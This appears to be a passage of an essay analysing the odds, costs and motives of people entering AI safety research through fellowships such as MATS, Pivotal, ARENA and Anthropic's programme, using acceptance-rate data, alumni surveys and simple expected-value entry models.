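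A person can have fairly good odds of getting a place somewhere even if every programme has a low acceptance rate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of public information about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. It also puts many acceptance rates below 3%, based on its author's unpublished research. If 3% of applications succeeded, 2,250 places would require 75,000 applications. These could come from 75,000 people who each apply once or from 7,500 who each apply ten times. In the second case, up to 30% of the people would get a place.

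Rejected applicants can also try again, and they have more chances to do so since MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants but only 6.2% of first-timers. People who came close the first time are more likely to return, so the difference doesn't show that a second attempt more than doubles anyone's chance. Some returning applicants will also have gained experience or learned what the form asks for.

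The biggest difference from a PhD is that a failed attempt takes much less time. MATS (2026) told summer applicants that most people finish the general application in one to two hours, though later stages take longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on individual streams and five on tests. Even ten failures of that length would take 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks, and most rejected applicants don't get as far as a work test.

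This makes the value of trying and failing (O) almost equal to the value of the alternative (A) in the entry rule. In the original example, failure left a person at 90 instead of 100, so she needed a 9.1% chance of success to make entry worthwhile. If failure leaves her at 99.9, she needs only a 0.1% chance. An applicant could therefore badly overestimate her chances and still be right to apply.

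MATS advises applicants to strengthen their profile with research programmes, technical bootcamps and their own projects, all of which take time beyond the hours spent on forms. Someone who leaves a job to do all this before she applies risks months of pay, which makes her position closer to a postdoc's.

### Where the fellows go

The best-known figure on careers comes from MATS. When advertising its ninth cohort, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. Its newer figure for those working on safety or security is 75%, but this covers everyone who graduated before 2026, including people who had less time to find a job. The difference therefore needn't mean that anyone left the field.

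An older survey shows how much such figures can depend on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers 72 alumni of the first four programmes, 46% of those who had taken part. Of those who answered, 78% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control means limiting the damage if they don't.) The true share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

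Internships and independent research are also much less secure than a tenure-track position. MATS found that among people who stayed on after one 2024 programme for an extension (a further period of funded research), 61% were working full-time on AI safety within about five months, while 33% were doing independent research. Some independent researchers live on grants that last a few months, so counting them as placed overstates their job security, a bit like counting postdocs as professors.

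In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, at least 83% of respondents from each listed cohort worked for an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part, so it treats the results as an upper bound.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and Pivotal, and found that around 80% were working in AI safety. He produced this figure quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye whether each person worked in the field, without a formal definition. Some of them were still fellows, and counting them as working in AI safety would raise the figure.

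Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, because many people never mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has joined a bank has less reason to mention it than someone looking for a job in AI safety. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and only 40% of the other half stayed in the field, then 60% of alumni stayed overall.

About 11% of the people in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, another research fellowship. Clay finds this surprising, because all nine programmes are supposed to lead directly to jobs. A second fellowship might give someone the extra months she needs to change careers, but it could also keep her waiting without bringing her closer to a job, as some postdocs do.

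Even an accurate 80% figure wouldn't show that fellowships cause people to work in AI safety, because programmes choose applicants with relevant skills and a strong interest in the field. Many of them might have found a job there anyway.

### The applicants nobody follows

None of these figures cover rejected applicants, who are the large majority. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, 50 get in, and 40 of those go on to work in AI safety. If none of the other 950 enter the field another way, 4% of all applicants reach it. If 10% of them do, the share is 13.5%, and if 30% do, it is 32.5%. A typical applicant's odds of entering the field therefore depend much more on what happens after a rejection than on whether 80% or 60% of fellows stay.

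A good way to study how MATS affects careers would be to start with the 63 people on its waiting list. Mentors had ranked them too, so they were probably similar to the people with the lowest-ranked offers. If most of those who never got a place were working in AI safety two years later, the fellowship would matter less than its alumni figures suggest.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* raises the worry that the field loses promising people because selection is partly random. That may well happen, but without data on what rejected applicants do next, nobody can say how many leave. Some rejected applicants are qualified but there was no room for them, while others applied to the wrong track or would need years of training.

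Rejection letters rarely help applicants tell which group they are in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected letters from about 20 organisations and found that almost all encouraged people to reapply. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, though many applicants to advanced programmes have already taken them. Some letters were only a few sentences long.

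Unlike a published admission rate, a letter can give an applicant evidence about her own standing. Lateral Workshop, one of the programmes, sends its strongest rejected applicants a separate letter saying that they were among the strongest. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. If a programme tells everyone to try again, a person with a 1% chance gets the same encouragement as one with a 26% chance.

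### A calculator for applicants

Fellowships often publish a low rate and then urge people not to take it too seriously. Pivotal tells prospective applicants that its rate of around 3% sounds intimidating but "shouldn't do most of the work in your decision". It also offers them a calculator, which treats an application as a bet:

value of applying = p(S + I − W) + £10 − C

Here p is the applicant's chance of a place, S is the stipend, and W is the income she would give up during the fellowship. I is the value she puts on everything else, including her career and the good her work might do. The £10 is the value of what she learns by applying, and C is the value of the time the application takes.

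Pivotal gives two fictional examples. The last row of the table adds the chance each person would need for applying to be worthwhile.

| | Undergraduate | Early-career professional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Stipend (S) | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Other benefits (I) | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up (W) | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying (C) | £80 | £180 |
| Value of applying | £180 | −£20 |
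| Chance needed | 0.6% | 11.3% |

The undergraduate should apply even though her chance is below average. The professional has a much better chance but gives up so much income that applying isn't quite worth it. If he could finish the application in two hours instead of three, applying would be worth £40 to him. Pivotal reached the same conclusion about length and shortened its form in 2026.

If the undergraduate spent 22 hours on her application, as yeedrag did for MATS, the cost at £20 an hour would be £440 and she would need a 3.4% chance. But she could fill in the general form first and spend more time only if she advanced, when her chance would be higher.

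The weakest number in the calculation is I, which applicants have to make up. Pivotal suggests that someone who thinks AI safety is the world's most pressing problem might value the contribution at tens of thousands of "moral pounds". That would be too much if a nearly equal runner-up would otherwise take the place. The full value makes more sense if the place would otherwise stay empty, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. If I were set to zero, the undergraduate would still come out £20 ahead, but the professional would lose money whatever the chance of success.

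Pivotal also has an interest in attracting applicants. It advises people to apply if a negative result feels wrong or a positive result leaves them unsure. But it accepts that some people shouldn't apply, such as someone with a 1% chance, a good job and doubts about an AI safety career.

### Too few seniors and too many juniors

Applicants also hear that the field needs them. MATS describes reducing the risks from AI as one of the world's most urgent and "talent-constrained" challenges. The claim of a shortage may seem odd when the field turns away about 19 in 20 applicants.

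Interviews with employers help to explain this. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said there were many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust.

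Suppose ten senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, and 300 capable juniors apply for the 30 posts. One more senior researcher would add three posts, while another 100 applicants would add none. The organisations that say they lack people and the 270 rejected juniors who say there are too few jobs are therefore both right. More money wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because it takes years to turn a junior researcher into a good supervisor.

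The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Teichman presents his findings as impressions from interviews. Some large organisations had people who could supervise newcomers but couldn't hire any because of internal limits on staff numbers. MATS trains and places researchers, so it benefits if people believe the field needs more of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports the explanation but acknowledges relying heavily on MATS for information.

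The shortage cannot simply be one of willing supervisors either. MATS accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, compared with all of them in summer 2022. It may have lacked the money or space for more, or doubted that the others would be good mentors.

A shortage of a skill also doesn't guarantee good odds for people who want to learn it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both technology and policy. Yet 3.8% of the 2026 applicants who chose MATS's policy and strategy track got an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of these offers were for other work.) A student interested in policy doesn't yet have the experience that employers need.

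The need for juniors may also shrink before today's applicants are ready. The employers Teichman interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. Senior engineers were already better at using these systems because they could recognise and correct bad code.

The 80% figure describes people who left MATS before 2025. Applicants who rely on it face the same problem as students in the cobweb model, who respond to the salaries of people who trained when there was less competition. For 80% of the roughly 2,250 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 to work in AI safety, the field would need room for about 1,800 of them. It would need fewer new jobs than that, because some fellows already work in the field or will do another fellowship first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no good estimate of the field's size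 more recent than 2023, so it is hard to judge whether even 900 new jobs is realistic.

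## 2022 to 2026: Which forces draw newcomers into AI safety research

Someone who applies to MATS may overrate her chances, want to do research, hope to prevent a catastrophe, or expect the training to lead to a good job in the AI industry. No one appears to have published a survey in which AI safety newcomers estimated their chances of getting a job in the field and researchers later checked who got one. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how much pay newcomers would give up for independence or for the mission.

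Applicants explain their motives on forms, but they have good reason to stress the mission, even if they mainly want a better-paid job. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that, for some cohorts, reviewers scored applicants' motivation for AI safety, and mentors later rated fellows on "mission alignment". ARENA, a five-week technical bootcamp in London, teaches skills that are also useful in ordinary AI development, so it prefers applicants who seem likely to go into safety.

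### Low odds and repeated applications

Applying at 3% odds shows only that the applicant thinks her chance is high enough to make applying worthwhile, not that she is overconfident. For the undergraduate in Pivotal's example, that threshold was 0.6%, so she could put her chance at 1%, a third of the programme's average, and still apply. Even if thousands of people apply, most of them could be too pessimistic about their chances.

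Better evidence would come from asking applicants to estimate their own chances before they heard back. ARENA came closest by asking participants, at the start and end of its course, how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them.

| Cohort | Start (out of 10) | End (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

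A person can be sure the field suits her and still think she has only a one-in-five chance of getting a job in it. The question also went only to people already admitted to the course.

At the end of the programme, ARENA also asked its two 2026 cohorts how well they had judged their technical knowledge five weeks earlier. In the first cohort, about equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it or got it right. In the second, most said they had got it about right, a sizeable minority said they had underestimated it, and only two said they had overestimated it. These participants don't resemble the Illinois law students, almost all of whom expected to be in the top half of their class. But they were assessing their own judgement in hindsight, and the question was about their knowledge, not their job prospects.

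ARENA could easily test how accurately participants judge their own chances by asking each one for the probability of having a full-time safety job a year later, then checking how many do. The three cohorts had 82 participants in total. With that many people, a gap of more than about 11 percentage points between the average forecast and the share who had such jobs would be hard to attribute to chance.

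Repeat applications are ambiguous too. In the earlier example, one applicant in ten is strong and has a 26% chance at each programme, while the others have a 1% chance. An applicant who doesn't know which group she is in should become less hopeful with every rejection.

| Rejections so far | Chance that she is a strong applicant | Chance at the next programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 2.9% |
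| 5 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Even after ten rejections, the applicant's chance of success is twice the 0.6% needed to make a short form worth filling in. If each application took 22 hours, she would need a 3.4% chance, so she should apply once and then stop. Whether persistence is a mistake depends on how long each application takes, which a count of applications doesn't show.

The table also assumes that she never improves, when in fact a rejected applicant can learn what reviewers want. In *Lateral workshop applications*, an organiser says that the reviewers surely turned down a handful of people because they misread how those people had presented their backgrounds. The organisers decided to interview nearly everyone who could explain the field's priorities, which an applicant can learn before the next round. She may also find help she hadn't known about. In a comment on *Analysis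 of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on a survey for the group AI Safety Support recalled that many respondents wanted help that already existed. (The share was a guess from memory, somewhere between 20% and 70%.)

Returning applicants at MATS get better results, but this doesn't show whether people persist because they learn or because they are stubborn. A programme could find out by asking returning applicants to estimate their chances before and after each decision. A stubborn applicant would give the same high estimate every time, while one who learns would lower it after a rejection and raise it again only after gaining a skill or useful advice.

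### Why newcomers favour research over operations

The "taste for science" that Roach and Sauermann describe includes independence, publishing and peer recognition. Fellowships offer some of these more than others. At Anthropic, an AI company that has run a safety research fellowship since early 2025, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and help shape it. Over 65% of the fellows have published work from their four months there. Newcomers can therefore publish quickly, but they have much less freedom than a professor to set their own agenda.

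The best evidence that newcomers prefer research concerns students who run AI safety groups at universities. They have practised the skills needed for operations (contracts, hiring, finance) and for field-building (drawing people into the field and training them). Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most of them aim to become researchers. It gives two reasons: they usually study computer science or a related subject, and technical jobs tend to pay better. It does not give independence as a reason.

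Each explanation predicts something different. If organisers prefer research to operations because of pay, they should become more interested in operations when the salaries match. If the reason is technical training, organisers who study history should be less drawn to technical research than those who study computer science. If it is a taste for independence, organisers should still prefer research at equal pay, especially those who dislike working on other people's projects. Nobody seems to have made any of these comparisons.

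The same pattern could arise without any preference for research if research has more programmes. Suppose 100 students like research and operations equally, and each picks at random from 20 research programmes and two operations programmes. About 91 would end up in research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the field trains disproportionately few generalists, who fill operations and field-building jobs.

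Some people may apply to research fellowships because they want a job other than research. Many operations roles require knowledge of AI safety and proof of commitment to it, and a fellowship is the usual way to acquire both. An aspiring programme manager could therefore reasonably spend three months on a research project, and her application would be mistaken for evidence that she likes research.

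Many people also seem to want generalist jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotal evidence that these openings often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The student organisers' preference for research may therefore not be typical of people who want to enter the field. It may not be very firm either, since more organisers now consider field-building after recent efforts by Kairos, which supports their groups. There are no figures on how many changed their minds.

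Prestige may also draw newcomers into research. In most organisations, people compete to be in charge because leaders get more money and status. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that in AI safety, founders and leaders often get no more of either than technical researchers, while taking on more risk. A student who chose research for its prestige would behave much like one who chose it for its freedom.

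### When a poor personal bet can help others

The mission is different from the other motives because it can justify entry even for someone who knows the odds, doesn't especially enjoy research and expects to lose money. The argument is easier to examine if the entry rule has a separate term for benefit to others:

p(F + wB) + (1 − p)O + T > A

B is the benefit to other people if the entrant succeeds, and w is the weight she gives to a unit of their benefit compared with a unit of her own. F now covers only the job's value to her.

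In the original example, a chance of 5% made entering worth 95.5 to the entrant, compared with 100 for the alternative. Suppose success would do 20,000 units of good for others, and she gives each unit a hundredth of the weight of her own. Then wB is 200, and entering is worth

0.05 × (200 + 200) + 0.95 × 90 = 105.5

She should enter, even though she expects to be worse off herself. She already judges her chances correctly, so telling her the true odds wouldn't change her mind. Entering is the right choice only if wB is above 90. Someone who gives strangers 1/400 of the weight she gives herself has a wB of only 50 and should stay out.

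A second part of the argument is that risk matters less to people who plan to give their money away. *Salary or startup?* (Shulman, 2012), an article for 80,000 Hours, reports that the founding teams of American start-ups with venture capital made $9.2 million on average, but that about two-thirds of the companies left their founders with less than $1 million. A founder who wants the money for herself gains less from each extra million, so by a standard estimate of how much people dislike risk, the gamble is worth only about $0.9 million to her. If she plans to give the money away, she can value it at close to $9.2 million, because the tenth vaccine she pays for helps a child as much as the first one did.

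*Be more ambitious*, a later essay from 80,000 Hours, extends this reasoning to careers in general. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives saves 20 on average, while a 90% chance of saving 10 saves nine. But someone who takes the 10% chance will probably save nobody, and many people want to feel sure that they did some good. The essay treats that wish as a mistake for anyone who aims to help, although it advises caution about one's own money, health and happiness.

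It also claims that people who aim high face less competition than they might expect, because governments and charities avoid projects that will probably fail. That may be true of founding an unusual charity, but AI safety fellowships turn away the large majority of applicants.

There is only indirect evidence that newcomers have this motive. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom had been in the field for less than two years. The respondents placed a high value on compassion and a low value on tradition. But Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, and rewarded each eligible response with a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation, which appeals most to people who already care about the cause. The survey also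 didn't put the same questions to machine-learning engineers outside safety, so it's unclear whether compassion distinguishes people who enter the field.

The researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve the alignment problem, so their reason for working on it was not certainty that the field would succeed. A small chance of a very large benefit is one reason to carry on anyway.

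### Whether someone else would have taken the place

As with the runner-up for a faculty post, the 20,000 units in the example overstate the benefit if a rejected applicant would have done much the same work. Let G be the good the entrant does in the job, H the good her replacement would have done, and r the chance that anyone would have replaced her. Then

B = G − rH

Suppose G is 20,000 and H is 19,000.

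| Chance of a replacement (r) | Benefit she adds (B) | Worth of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 105.5 |
| 50% | 10,500 | 100.75 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 96.0 |

Entry stops being worthwhile once r exceeds 58%. An altruist with a close substitute should therefore stay out, although her work would be just as valuable as in the first row.

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give*, citing the philosopher William MacAskill, holds that a charity worker usually does only marginally more good than the person who would have replaced her. It suggests comparing a charity job with a lucrative career that could pay for at least one equally competent charity worker. People who earn to give typically donate 20–50% of their salary, according to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*. For an altruist, the value of the alternative (A) includes the good those donations would do, which makes entry harder to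 justify.

One reply is that donations may achieve less in AI safety than in other causes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants in this field, and that they already leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. An engineer who gives $50,000 through one of these overstretched teams may add less than $50,000 worth of work. She could instead find a good project and fund it directly, though that takes knowledge and time.

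Defenders can also point to the fellowship places that stay empty. If a programme would leave a place unfilled rather than lower its standard, r is close to zero for that place. An applicant usually can't tell whether this is true of her place.

Another reply is that the person she displaces may still contribute elsewhere. If the runner-up gets a place at another programme and does equally good work there, nothing is lost. But he may displace someone else, who displaces a third person, and if the number of jobs is fixed, the chain ends with someone who leaves the field. The entrant then adds the difference between her work and that last person's, plus whatever good that person does in another career. That could be much more than the difference between her work and the runner-up's.

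*Be more ambitious* argues that the most successful people in research often account for a big share of all the good done. This gives an applicant a reason to apply only if she is more likely to become one of them than the person who would otherwise get the place. Suppose two people compete for a place, and each has a 10% chance of making a discovery worth 1,000 units of good and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Either would do 100 units of good on average. If the winner makes the discovery, she may feel irreplaceable, but her decision to apply added nothing on average.

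MATS's data on its fellows suggest that this situation is common. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS concludes that reviewers can at best spot the weakest applicants, and that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. If experienced reviewers can't tell which of two strong applicants will do better, the applicants probably can't either.

The best reply may be that some entrants eventually create jobs. A newcomer who becomes a good supervisor in five years lets an organisation hire juniors it would otherwise have turned down, as in the earlier example where one more senior researcher added three posts. This is a good reason to enter for someone who wants to manage people, and a weaker one for someone who hopes to avoid management. It is no reason to enter if the person who would otherwise have taken the job would have become just as good a supervisor.

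### Estimates of one's own impact

B is also harder to check than p. Applicants can look up admission rates, but there is no record of how much good a safety paper did, so they have to guess. Those who guess too high are more likely to enter. Suppose the true wB is 50 for three people, who estimate it at 20, 50 and 110. Only the third estimate is above the tipping point of 90, so only that person enters. She overestimated wB by 60 points, compared with an average of 10 across all three.

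A strong sense of calling may also bias how people judge their own ability. In research on callings, young musicians with a stronger calling came to rate their ability more highly, whatever their actual ability. Nobody has tested whether this happens in AI safety.

*Be more ambitious* acknowledges that people in some other fields are overconfident. Over 75% of American college basketball players in the top division expected to turn professional, and about 2% did. But the essay argues that people who want to do good are more often too cautious than too bold. The reasons it gives are mostly about institutions: an official whose first five projects fail will probably lose his job, while a success brings him little reward. That explains why a government agency avoids risks, but it doesn't show that a 22-year-old who applies to MATS underrates herself.

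The essay's main example of success has also been discredited. It presents Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire in his twenties who had pledged his wealth to good causes, as proof of what ambition can achieve. His cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The essay does warn that aiming high makes sense only when the possible good far exceeds the possible harm, and that people should usually avoid projects that could do serious damage, but it did not anticipate the damage in his case.

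Safety research could do harm too, for instance if a method that makes an AI system more reliable also makes it more powerful. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers generally rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might advance AI's capabilities, but about two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suggest that these views may be consistent because capabilities are advancing so fast that safety researchers can hardly speed them up. If that's wrong, B could be negative for some projects, and a higher chance of success would then make entry worse.

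### Pressure from short forecasts

A newcomer who expects powerful AI within a few years may feel that she has to join now or not at all. *Be more ambitious* gives a general form of this reasoning, that if one's actions matter far more in one scenario than in the others, it can be best to act as if that scenario will happen. Someone who believes that safety work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon would then plan for an early arrival even if she thinks a late one is more likely.

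This works for choosing how to help others, but not for supporting herself. If powerful AI turns out to be 20 years away, she will still have spent her savings and left her degree unfinished. The essay addresses this by advising readers to limit what they could lose before they aim high.

Short forecasts can also weaken the case for entering. Suppose our entrant needs two years of training and thinks there is a 40% chance that AI companies and governments will have made the important decisions by then. If nobody would replace her, the remaining 60% of the benefit reduces wB from 200 to 120, and entering is worth 101.5, which is still enough. If there is a 50% chance that someone would replace her, wB falls from 105 to 63, and entering is worth only 98.65. She might do better in a job that uses her present skills immediately.

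She may also think that AI will soon do her current job, which lowers the value of staying in it (A). But if her fallback is the same kind of job, its value (O) falls too. In the last example, taking five points off both A and O leaves entering worth 93.9 and staying worth 95, so the gap hardly changes.

People may also feel more urgency than their colleagues do. Most of the alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' 2024 survey did not expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) within five years, but they believed that their colleagues did. A newcomer who shared that belief and adopted the forecast she attributed to her colleagues would have expected it sooner than most of them did. Forecasts have probably changed since, and the community's could have been too early or too late. The survey also can't show whether anyone entered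 the field because of a forecast.

### Good jobs in the AI industry

A more practical explanation is that AI safety training is a sensible career move. A physicist who learns to train and test language models can probably find a well-paid job in the AI industry even if she never gets one in safety. Her fallback, O in the entry rule, is therefore high. If it is worth 110 instead of 90, entering is worth 114.5, even with no benefit to others. With no chance of a safety job, she would still get 110, more than the 100 she has now.

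This works best for people who couldn't get such a job before. Someone who already has an offer from an AI company may value it at 120 today and 110 after a failed attempt at safety research. Entering is also worth 114.5 to her, but that is less than 120, so she should take the offer.

Many recent trainees come from outside the industry. ARENA reports that a large proportion of its May and June 2026 cohort were PhD students and postdocs hoping to leave academia, from fields as different as epidemiology and particle physics. For them, having AI safety as a good alternative may make a poor academic job market less frightening. The previous cohort had more mid-career software engineers, who were more likely to have well-paid options already.

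Stipends divide the two groups in the same way. MATS pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, which is a raise for a typical postdoc. Shulman's fictional Google engineer, on $120,000 a year in 2012, would earn about $27,700 in that time and would lose almost half of it by taking the stipend instead. The stipend alone can't explain why people with jobs like that apply, though they may see the fellowship as an investment in a better job later.

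Anthropic's hiring figures suggest that such an investment can lead to a job. More than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic aimed the first round, in 2025, at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to change fields.

An applicant's odds are much lower than 35%, since she has to get a place first. If Anthropic admitted 3% of applicants, her chance of getting both the place and the job would be about 1%. Anthropic might have hired some of the fellows even without the programme.

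Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026, six had a full-time AI safety job lined up, but all six had secured it before the course began. Another 19 were in a hiring process, applying or planning to apply. The course may well have improved their chances, but by then it had not led to a confirmed job for anyone.

A safety job at an AI company can offer both money and the mission, so it is hard to tell from fellows' later jobs which of the two drew them in. The number who leave safety for other work at the same companies would be better evidence. By a rough estimate, about 30 of the 647 fellows whose LinkedIn profiles were used for one of the earlier 80% figures work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That is fewer than one would expect if most fellows had only wanted a way into the industry, though the profiles may miss some people who made that move.

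The same fallback is also worth different amounts to different people. Someone who thinks AI companies are moving dangerously fast may turn down a well-paid job building more powerful systems, or take it and feel bad about it, so O is low for her even if the salary is high. A colleague without those worries can fall back on the same job if research doesn't work out.

Having a good fallback isn't evidence against the mission as a motive either. *Be more ambitious* tells altruists to arrange a backup plan so that they can risk aiming high, so a person who enters only because she could return to a good job may still be doing it for the sake of others. Researchers could estimate what the mission is worth to her with Stern's method, which compares job offers made to the same person. Suppose a fellow is offered $120,000 a year by a safety non-profit and $200,000 by an AI company for similar work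 on an ordinary product. If fellows often took the first offer, something about safety work would have to be worth at least $80,000 a year to them. If they took safety jobs only when these paid as well, money would be enough to explain their choices.
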